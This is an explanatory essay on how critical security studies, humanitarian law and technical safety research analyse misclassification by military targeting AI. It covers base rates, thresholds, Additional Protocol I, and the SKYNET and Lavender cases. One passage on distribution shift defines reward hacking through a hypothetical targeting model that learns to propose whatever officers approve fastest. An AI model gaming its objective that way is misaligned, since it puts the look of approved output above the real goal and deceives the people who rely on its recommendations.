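# How critical security studies, humanitarian law and technical AI safety describe the same failures

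## Three research communities and their words for failure

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use artificial intelligence to sort people, vehicles and buildings into categories, such as fighter or civilian, wanted or not wanted, and weapons store or ordinary house. Some of this software only ranks cases for an analyst, while some recommends actions or targets to the people who formally decide, which engineers call a decision-support system. Both kinds can put a person or an object in the wrong category, an error that researchers call misclassification and that can kill people in war.

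Three groups of researchers study such errors. Scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, ask who defined the threat and who was harmed as a result. Specialists in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, ask whether anyone breached a duty. Technical safety researchers, who try to make AI systems reliable and keep them to their intended goals, ask which property of the data, the objective or the model produced the error. All three answers can be true of the same event, but they lead to different remedies, and evidence that persuades one group often doesn't persuade the others.

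### Critical security studies

Critical security scholars study how officials, companies and soldiers come to treat someone as a threat, whereas most research on security takes threats as given and looks for the best defence. They publish in books and in journals such as *International Political Sociology* and *Big Data & Society*, and their evidence comes from interviews, documents (official, leaked or filed in court) and history. Much of their work on algorithms draws on science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use technical systems in practice. In Bellanova, Irion and colleagues' *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (2021), a written discussion among six scholars, Francesco Ragazzi complains that the field had looked at technologies for decades without asking "what they actually do", and credits STS with changing that.

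*Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) examines how a person becomes an enemy and then a target. It opens with a US helicopter attack in a Baghdad suburb in July 2007, reconstructed from gun-camera video leaked by Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, and from the testimony of Ethan McCord, a US soldier on the ground. The crew mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons. Other men nearby do seem to have carried weapons, as McCord acknowledges. After the first attack, a van stopped to pick up a wounded man. The crew reported that a black "Bongo truck", a type of vehicle that soldiers associated with insurgents, was possibly collecting bodies and weapons. The van was blue, and a father was driving it with his two small children inside. Because of the report, the crew got the permission to fire that they had been requesting.

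The case, recorded in a leaked video, involved no machine learning. Suchman and colleagues use it because the recording shows that a stereotyped description came first, then the authorisation, then the fire. They do not argue that every target is invented or that force is never justified. A single video cannot show how often crews make such mistakes, which is the first thing a technical reader would want to know.

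Other work in the field relies on documents alone. Aradau and Blanke (2015), in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, compared official defences of US and British mass surveillance with debates inside computer science. President Obama had reassured Americans that the National Security Agency collected only metadata, such as the length of a call, and not what anyone said. Aradau and Blanke traced this defence to a ranking used in information science textbooks, with data at the bottom, information above it and knowledge at the top, and pointed out that information scientists had long disputed the ranking. In one lawsuit, a group of computer scientists told the court that the line between metadata and content was unclear and shifted with technical standards. Aradau and Blanke also argued that their own colleagues had paid too little attention to such disputes. A weakness of their method is that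 it assumes the agencies' secret techniques resemble the public state of the art, which the documents cannot confirm.

Critical scholars disagree about basic terms. In the discussion by Bellanova and colleagues, Kristina Irion, who writes on public law, asks whether "violence" should cover only algorithms that are intended to harm and do so, with other words used for unfairness and exploitation. Irion argues that if all datafication is violent, there is no non-violent alternative and the criticism loses its point. Rune Saugmann answers that such a clear line would be hard to draw in practice, and the published discussion leaves the disagreement unresolved.

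Researchers also split over how new any of this is. *Algorithmic Reason* (Aradau and Blanke, 2022) describes one camp that sees a rupture, even a slide into "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, and another that sees old inequalities continuing by new means. It places the STS scholar Ruha Benjamin near the second camp. Benjamin holds that algorithmic discrimination comes from wider social and political processes as well as from skewed data or a lack of diversity among engineers. If that is right, cleaning the data will remove only part of the problem. Aradau and Blanke try to avoid overstating either continuity or rupture. Blanke's background in computer science also shows that the research communities overlap.

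### Technical safety research

Technical researchers publish mainly at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, in preprints, and in the reports that AI companies issue with new models. They accept measurements and experiments as evidence, preferably ones that another team can repeat. Alignment research, the part of the field that deals with goals, mostly studies language models and software agents, not weapons. A technical account of a targeting error therefore tends to come from neighbouring work on robustness (whether a model keeps working when its inputs change), calibration (whether cases that score 80 percent are correct 80 percent of the time) and human factors (how people use machines). Human-factors researchers gave the field the term automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

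The basic tool for describing a classifier's errors is the confusion matrix, a table that sets the system's outputs against the truth. Suppose that a system screens 10,000 vehicles in a district and that 100 of them really carry weapons. The base rate, the share of the population that truly belongs to the category, is then 1 percent. The system gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. With invented but plausible numbers, the result might look like this:

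| | Carrying weapons | Not carrying weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 harmless vehicles in the top row are false positives. The 10 armed vehicles in the second row are misses. By most everyday standards the system is good, since it catches 90 percent of the armed vehicles and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 95 percent. Yet only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15 percent, are correct, because harmless vehicles outnumber armed ones by 99 to 1. (A system that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99 percent.) In general, if *s* is the share of true cases caught, *f* the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged and *b* the base rate, then

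share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes, two in three flags are correct. So an error rate measured in one place means little in another until someone knows how common the category is there.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A stricter setting might catch only 60 of the 100 armed vehicles and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, raising the share of correct flags to 38 percent and the number of misses to 40. Statistics alone cannot determine which setting is better. If a false positive does harm *F*, a miss does harm *M*, and the score *p* is a well-calibrated probability, then flagging has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and not flagging has an expected harm of *pM*. Flagging does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a wrongful strike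 is nine times as bad as a missed weapon should therefore require a probability above 90 percent. Whoever sets the threshold makes a moral and political judgement about how bad each error is, even if they don't realise it.

To fill in the table's columns, researchers also need ground truth, the labelled examples they use to train the classifier and measure its accuracy. In a war, those labels often come from the same analysts whose judgement the software is meant to assist, and it may be impossible to check them by inspecting the vehicle afterwards. Some critical scholars go further and argue that security agencies have redefined accuracy.

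Two more terms describe failures that laboratory test results can miss. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it encounters in use, as when a model trained on desert images is used in a city. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a model achieves its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for every target that officers approve could learn to propose whatever they approve fastest.

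Technical researchers are also divided. Some study harms from systems already in use, such as error rates that differ between groups. Others worry most about future systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The two camps are separate enough that researchers have measured how little they overlap. Technical researchers also disagree about how well benchmark scores predict behaviour in the field, the question that matters most to a commander considering buying a system.

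### Humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to all sides of an armed conflict, whoever started it. Its specialists write in law reviews, military manuals and legal blogs, and they argue from treaties, drafting records, court judgments and state practice. The most important rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

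The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict may direct operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection under Article 51(3) only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship.

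The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), bans attacks even on lawful targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57, on precautions in attack, says that those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Article 36 obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as any of these.

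The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as legally required. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats it as undisputed that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities are customary. In *Status of Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, Rubinshtein (2022), speaking for Israel at the United Nations, committed the country to the customary rules that the Protocols reflect. The statement also named articles that Israel does not regard as custom, including those on the natural environment and on reprisals. That list was not exhaustive, but it did not include the rules above on distinction, doubt, proportionality or precautions.

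For *The Tyranny of Context*, Schmitt and Merriam (2015) interviewed Israeli military lawyers and commanders. They report that Israel accepts the rule of proportionality as the Protocol states it and regards both doubt rules as customary law. The interviews are good evidence of Israel's stated legal position but weaker evidence of what happens in operations, since the army did not let them see its classified rules of engagement.

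American lawyers have disagreed publicly about the doubt rule. From 2015 the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this position in July 2023. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the change in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), on West Point's Articles of War blog. She wrote that the law imposes a duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual sets out the department's view, which is not necessarily that of the whole US government.

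In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the army's top lawyer, welcomed the change as a correction that brought the manual into line with what US forces already did. He quotes the manual's example that being a man of military age is not enough, without further information, to make someone a target. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) also carried the opposing view from the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who call the customary status of the presumption unsettled. They point out that the drafters of Article 50(1) deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" to give soldiers a less legalistic rule that applies only once there is doubt, and they fear that a presumption without this limit will make troops hesitate. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because neither would permit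 an attack based on speculation. They disagree about where a soldier should start when there is no information either way.

Whether customary law requires weapons review is a harder question. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 binds states outside the Protocol. The United States does review new weapons, however, and Meier's duties include such reviews.

According to Schmitt and Merriam, Israel judges how much doubt is acceptable by whether a reasonable operator, after exhausting the feasible checks, would go ahead on the information available. One conference participant proposed a fixed standard of "more likely than not", which an engineer would recognise as a threshold of 50 percent. Schmitt and Merriam reject any fixed threshold. In their view, the acceptable doubt grows with the military advantage at stake and shrinks with the expected harm to civilians. This resembles the engineer's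 formula *F*/(*F* + *M*), with values of *F* and *M* that change from case to case. However, no court has put numbers on those values, and the legal judgement concerns one decision, whereas an engineer's threshold covers thousands. Schmitt and Merriam disagree with each other about apartment blocks. If fighters use one apartment, Israel treats the whole building as a single military objective, but one of the two would count damage to the other apartments as civilian harm whenever the attacker could feasibly hit that apartment alone.

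### One vehicle, three descriptions

In a hypothetical case, a farmer's pickup truck carrying irrigation pipes stops near a bridge for twenty minutes at dusk. A decision-support system gives it a score of 0.91 for "weapons transport". An officer looks at the image for a minute and approves a strike, which kills the farmer.

A critical security scholar would ask how stopping near a bridge came to be seen as suspicious, who wrote the category "weapons transport", whose vehicles supplied the examples, and why this district lives under constant surveillance when others do not. The scholar would look for procurement papers and training manuals, and would interview analysts and the farmer's neighbours. The remedy might be to abandon the category or end the surveillance. The scholar could see a more accurate model as a step backwards if it made the whole practice easier to defend.

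The lawyer asks what the officer knew at the time, and whether one minute of looking was everything feasible under Article 57 if a drone could have made another pass. Nasu and Watts in Articles of War read Article 52(3), the rule on objects whose status is in doubt, as leaving out means of transport, because people do not ordinarily use them only for civilian purposes. On that reading, the Protocol's doubt rules protect the farmer as a person but do not presume the pickup to be civilian, while the revised US manual covers both. If the officer did breach a duty, the remedies are investigation, discipline or prosecution, and better procedures for verifying targets. An investigator would need a record of what the system showed the officer. Opacity, the inability of outsiders to learn how a system reached its output, can hinder the investigation.

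To a technical researcher, the farmer is a false positive. The training images may have contained few irrigation pipes, which would be distribution shift, or the score may have been badly calibrated, so that vehicles scored at 0.91 carry weapons only a third of the time. The officer's quick approval looks like automation bias. The researcher would test each guess on stored images and past decisions, then collect new data, raise the threshold or redesign the screen to show the officer the uncertainty.

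The legal and technical verdicts on a strike can differ. If the officer made every feasible check and the mistake was reasonable, the strike may have been a false positive and still lawful, because lawyers judge the decision on what the attacker knew beforehand. If the pickup did carry rockets but was parked outside a crowded clinic, the classifier would have been right, but the strike could still have been illegal because of the danger to people nearby, which a confusion matrix does not measure.

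## SKYNET: scoring phone users in Pakistan

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran a programme called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA had good reason to look for them, because the CIA had located Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking one such courier, partly through calling patterns. But these couriers were far rarer than armed vehicles in a war zone.

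Almost all public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two slide presentations leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Intercept (2015) published them with a report on Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose phone had scored highly. The slides describe an experiment in some detail but contain very little about what came after it, and the NSA declined to explain how it used the results.

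### The experiment

The presentation on couriers in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is dated 5 June 2012. Analysts started with "a handful of courier selectors" and asked whether they could find others that behaved similarly. A selector is an identifier that the agency can search for, such as a phone number. The analysts scanned about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

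The NSA described each phone by 80 features drawn from metadata on its location, travel and contacts. The couriers' phones had connected through more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones, a sign of frequent travel. The second presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), on the wider programme, lists other behaviour that interested the agency: only receiving calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and staying overnight in another town.

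The analysts' positive examples were seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that someone else in the agency had told them belonged to couriers. Their first detector averaged the couriers' features and ranked every other phone by its distance from that average. Even at a threshold that missed half the couriers, it flagged 20 percent of ordinary phones.

The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard method that builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their results. They held out one courier pair, trained the forest to tell the others from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked how highly it scored the held-out pair. They repeated this for each of the seven pairs, assuming that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. At the same 50 percent miss rate, the share of ordinary phones flagged fell to 0.18 percent.

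To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these numbers to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell again, to 0.008 percent.

Finally, the analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million selectors. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen to monitor them. A random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", though they called the results preliminary. The visible part of the list included suspected Taliban and al-Qaeda members, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist", so a tasked phone was not necessarily a courier's phone.

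Zaidan's phone probably scored highest among those that had travelled between Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, and also noted his employer. As a reporter he had interviewed bin Laden and other militants, work that involves much the same travel and contacts as a courier's, and his case shows how closely a journalist's metadata can resemble a courier's. The slide also gave him a terrorist watch-list number, from which The Intercept inferred that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone, so his case doesn't show that the classifier put an innocent man on a watch list.

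### Scaling up to 55 million phones

Across 55 million selectors, a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000 false positives, and a rate of 0.008 percent produces 4,400. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both gave the larger figure. Nextgov treated the false positives as people, but the counts in the slides are of selectors, and one person may use several SIM cards.

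The number of correct flags depends on the number of real couriers, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. The table shows results for three guesses at that number, assuming that the classifier finds half of the couriers, as it did in the experiment.

| Courier phones in Pakistan (assumed) | Courier phones flagged | Share of flags correct, 0.18% false alarms | Share of flags correct, 0.008% false alarms |
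|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, between 90 and 99.5 percent of the flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, there would have to be about 8,800 courier phones in Pakistan for half the flags to be correct.

These figures are calculated, and the slides contain no list of 99,000 suspects. The analysts looked at the top 500, where the share of couriers was presumably higher, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much higher. A flag could still greatly help an analyst decide where to look next. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, a phone picked at random has a 1 in 55,000 chance of belonging to one, and a flag at the lower false-alarm rate raises that to about 1 in 10.

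### Too few couriers and a doubtful test

The best-known technical critic is Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which studies evidence of abuses. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) quotes his point that there are very few "known terrorists" on whom to train and test a model. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats his description of the NSA's methods as "ridiculously optimistic". He was more measured when he spoke to SC Magazine, saying that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

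One of Ball's worries was that the results would mean little if the analysts had trained and tested on the same records. They avoided this for the seven couriers by holding each pair out of training in turn. For the ordinary phones, the slides list 100,000 random selectors in training and 100,000 in testing, but it is unclear whether these were the same ones. A random forest fits its training examples closely, so reusing them in the test would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

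His complaint about numbers is harder to answer. With seven pairs, each one found or missed moves the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Finding three or four out of seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate from about 10 to 90 percent. The 0.008 percent false-alarm rate is just as fragile, because it amounts to eight phones in a test set of 100,000. The extra phone numbers from intelligence reports lowered the false-alarm rate but slightly worsened another measure, based on how near the top of the ranking the held-out couriers came. A single courier slipping a place or two could explain that. The analysts would have needed about 100 couriers to estimate the miss rate to within 10 percentage points either way. They would also have needed to know that the phones belonged to different people, since a courier with two phones could be in both the training data and the test.

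More examples of the same kind would not have made the sample representative. The NSA already knew its seven couriers, who may have been more careless than the ones it hadn't found. The random phones were easy to rule out, since most people don't travel back and forth between Peshawar and Lahore. A false-alarm rate averaged over the country doesn't show how heavily the errors fall on the minority who do. If 100,000 phones belonged to traders, drivers and reporters who travel like couriers, and all 4,400 false positives came from this group, its false-alarm rate would be 4.4 percent, 550 times the average.

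The analysts had encountered a version of this problem themselves. In their first experiments, the false alarm and miss rates were equal at 10 to 20 percent. Performance became "much worse" when they compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside the region. They reported this openly, but the final figure of 0.008 percent does not by itself show how much performance depended on the comparison group.

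### The case for a ranking

Sceptics of the press coverage replied that Ball was judging a search tool as if it were a target list. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the small training set risked over-optimistic results, but he thought the algorithm probably had an advisory role and people made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, questioned whether SKYNET's output had informed targeting at all, and if so, how.

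The second presentation gives some support to this view. It lists the courier models as one input among several, and a slide near the end shows a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. The purpose of the search also supports this view, because an agency that hopes a courier will lead it to his employers has a reason to watch him and keep him alive.

The reply is statistically sound. Checking a phone that has a 0.5 percent chance of belonging to a courier is worthwhile if missing a courier is at least 200 times as bad as wasting the check. Anyone who thinks a wrongful killing is worse than a missed enemy would require a far higher probability before a strike, so the same score can easily justify a check without justifying a strike.

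But a check can itself harm the person being checked. Zaidan wrote in a statement that reporters must be able to contact people freely, and that surveillance which hinders this violates press freedom. Few sources will talk to a reporter whose phone leads the NSA to them. A high score may also influence how an analyst interprets everything found afterwards. The reply that a high score only led to a check depends on what people did with the ranking, and the only public evidence of that is a few words on a slide.

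### From a score to a strike

Whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score is unknown. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". According to The Intercept, other leaked documents showed that phone tracking and metadata often helped identify drone targets. Neither fact connects this classifier to a particular strike. Headlines about thousands of innocent deaths relied on estimates that drones had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, but the slides are dated 2012. The NSA may have later improved the classifier or dropped it.

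Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his appearance in SKYNET meant he was probably on its list of people to kill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*, the court let him cite the leaked material but was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is also on the kill list. It found his claim too speculative to proceed. The ruling did not settle how the government used the scores, and it shows how hard it is for someone in Zaidan's position to find out.

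Many critics discuss SKYNET together with signature strikes, in which the attacker doesn't know who the targets are and relies on their pattern of behaviour. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy* from the Obama years, describes analysts using data to define typical "terrorist" behaviour and find people who match it, a practice it calls recently terminated. After Donald Trump took office, Cori Crider wrote in *Killer algorithms*, published in The Jordan Times, that such strikes made up most US drone attacks. Crider argued that software had almost certainly recommended a strike that killed a Yemeni man's relatives, because the United States admitted attacking unidentified people and had few human sources in Yemen. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on how the programme worked in general, not on evidence about that strike.

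The law does not forbid targeting people based on a pattern of behavior. Men whom a drone films firing mortars can be targeted for what they are doing, even if their names are unknown. Travel and SIM-swapping are different, because civilians do both. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* applies this reasoning to SKYNET. It finds no inherent legal difference between a classifier and a human informant, since both make mistakes and what matters is how much weight commanders give them. It objects to the classifier's reliance on metadata. Civilians lose protection through their own acts, but metadata mostly reveals associations and habits, so heavy use of it could gradually shift the test for targeting from what people do to whom they know. The article adds that governments put far more resources into models that find targets than into confirming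 that someone is a civilian.

The treaty rule on doubt comes from Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states and so doesn't cover a conflict with al-Qaeda. Just Security cites the Red Cross's observation that states have hardly addressed doubt in other kinds of armed conflict. But the disagreements among lawyers matter little if a score is the only evidence. With 1,000 couriers and the lower false-alarm rate, a flag is wrong nine times in ten, which would fail even the lenient standard of "more likely than not". A strike could be lawful only if other intelligence provided most of the evidence against the target.

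The law professor Ashley Deeks takes a similar position in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). She expected the US military to borrow the kind of software that American courts and police use to predict crime, and asked what it could learn from their troubles. Her main worry is that an army abroad knows far less about the population than domestic users of such software do, and may misread what it does know. Researchers who built a model for bail decisions in New York had the records of more than 500,000 defendants, knew which of them had been rearrested, and tested the model on another 200,000. In Yemen, an army might misread gun ownership, which means little there because many men carry a gun. Deeks also describes a neighbourhood pastor who befriends troubled young men and gets a high threat score because of the company he keeps, which is close to Zaidan's situation.

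Deeks thinks such tools might reduce human bias and does not want the military to give them up. She wants commanders to treat a prediction as one piece of evidence, weigh it by the past performance of the system that made it, and keep retesting that system. She also warns of a "double black box", an algorithm that is hard to explain inside an operation that is already secret, and urges the government to publish the legal basis and general purpose of its algorithms. Her advice to weigh predictions by past performance would be hard to follow with SKYNET, because it requires a record of how earlier flags turned out, and the slides contain none.

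### Whether better data would help

Ball's objections and most of Deeks's are requests for better evidence. Two critical scholars doubt that evidence of this kind can settle the matter.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman separates whether a weapon hits the point its operator chose from whether the person there was a legitimate target, two questions that official praise of "precision" runs together. A missile can hit the chosen point exactly and still kill someone whom nobody had good reason to attack. Suchman builds on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, where accuracy meant landing near a known installation. In counterterrorism, she argues, officials kept the word while the target itself became uncertain. Her example is John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who suggested in 2012 that no earlier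 weapon had distinguished so effectively between a terrorist and innocent civilians.

Suchman contrasts this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for 3,341 people killed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau classed 52 as high-profile targets, 724 as children or other civilians, and the remaining 2,565, about 77 percent, as "other". The public record did not establish who most of the dead were or whether they were innocent, so outsiders had no way to test Brennan's boast.

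Suchman's article is about drone video and Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis project, so its argument needs some adjustment to fit SKYNET. Unlike a missile's margin of error, a false-alarm rate does concern the choice of person. But it measures only how well the classifier separates phones the agency had labelled from random ones, not whether the label picks out people who threaten anyone. Engineers know this distinction well. Suchman notes that critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence project of the 1980s, separated whether a system met its specification from whether the specification suited the world.

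In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the geographer Louise Amoore argues that a classifier's claim to truth is always relative to its ground truth, the labelled data. Even if someone objects that a score is false about a particular person, it remains "true" in relation to that data. She adds that the many doubts involved in building a model disappear when it reduces them to a single number on which an official can act.

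SKYNET's labels strengthen this argument. The analysts received the first seven from colleagues and, as far as the slides show, accepted them without checking. They chose the additional phone numbers partly for their travel patterns and then trained a classifier that relied on travel, which is close to circular. They tested the classifier in the field by counting how many top-ranked phones the NSA was already monitoring, so agreement with the agency's existing suspicions counted as success. If the NSA was already monitoring Zaidan's phone, his high score improved the result.

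In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) make the related argument that security agencies, which once looked for an enemy, now construct the "other" as an anomaly, a departure from the pattern in the data. This fits SKYNET less well. It suits the wider programme's interest in odd handset habits, but the random forest scored phones by their resemblance to those of known couriers, so an unusual phone that did not resemble them would have scored low.

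Taken strictly, Amoore's argument is too strong, because whether a man carried letters for bin Laden is a fact about him that investigators can sometimes discover without the classifier's data. The NSA could have drawn 100 flagged phones at random, mixed them with unflagged phones that travelled as much, and given them all to investigators who didn't know the scores. If 10 of the flagged phones had turned out to belong to couriers, the true share among all flagged phones would probably have been between 5 and 18 percent. This test would have answered Ball's objection and much of Amoore's, provided that the investigators didn't rely on the same intelligence reports.

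That condition is hard to meet. Suchman cites a study by Jon Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq and found that its targeting process mostly reinforced the unit's own view of the world. Labels are also scarce. Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google's parent company, said in 2017 that applying AI to terrorism was difficult because, fortunately, "terrorism is very rare".

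Suchman concludes that there is no technological solution. That seems too strong a claim about identifying couriers, since a careful study could reduce the errors or show that the tool was useless, but it seems right about deciding whom a state may kill. Under the Red Cross guidance that Deeks summarises, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through an act that does enough harm, causes it directly and is meant to help one side against the other. Members of an armed group may also be targets, though lawyers dispute who counts as a member. A courier with orders for an attack and a courier with letters to a leader's family could leave the same trail of cell towers. Even with a recording of every call they made, someone would still have to decide whether either man was a lawful target.

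## Lavender: a target list with a known error rate

The Israeli army reportedly checked the accuracy of Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Army staff concluded that about one in ten of the people Lavender had marked was not a militant, and the army used the list anyway. The NSA's slides, by contrast, don't show how many of the phones SKYNET flagged belonged to couriers.

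*‘Lavender’* (2024) is an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published jointly with its sister publication, Local Call. Abraham spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began with Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI to find targets. The army denies much of what they said.

### What the officers described

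The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, and only after lengthy cross-checking of the evidence on each man. After 7 October it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it often didn't know who they were.

The army used Lavender to find them. The system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.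 At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged the system 90 percent accurate. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior targets, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, because telling a male voice from a female one doesn't take long, and did dozens a day.

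Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a man on the target list came home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night, and for junior targets it used unguided bombs because guided ones were expensive. One officer said the rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said 15. For senior commanders, the army several times authorised strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

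The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the list. Another said that the army loaded tens of thousands of marked people into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. B. recalled that the allowance for civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. Any estimate of how many people died because of a Lavender rating depends heavily on whose account is right.

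### The army's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave a very different account in its published response to The Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition, and require commanders to weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike rather than by category. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians, a claim the six officers partly confirmed. It also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, which is compatible with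 a US intelligence estimate cited by +972 that about 45 percent were not.

The weakest part of the IDF's response is its denial that any predictive system exists. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by how closely they resemble known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. The dispute over human checks is harder to settle, because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did.

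Later work has not settled it either. In *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of military cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite Washington Post reporting from December 2024 and conclude that the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still relies on the 20-second account. Sylvia (2025) thinks the number of targets the IDF struck makes a careful process less likely, and argues that the army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

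### One in ten of whom?

The 10 percent figure is the share of people on the list who didn't belong there, which engineers call the false discovery rate. A false-positive rate, like SKYNET's false-alarm figures, is instead a share of all harmless people. If the list had 37,000 names and one in ten was wrong, it contained 3,700 wrong names. If Gaza had 40,000 militants, the false-positive rate among its other 2.26 million residents would be 0.16 percent. A false-positive rate of 10 percent would have meant wrongly flagging 226,000 people. The rarity of militants, which made a SKYNET flag unlikely to be correct, is already reflected in Lavender's figure because the staff measured errors among the people it had flagged.

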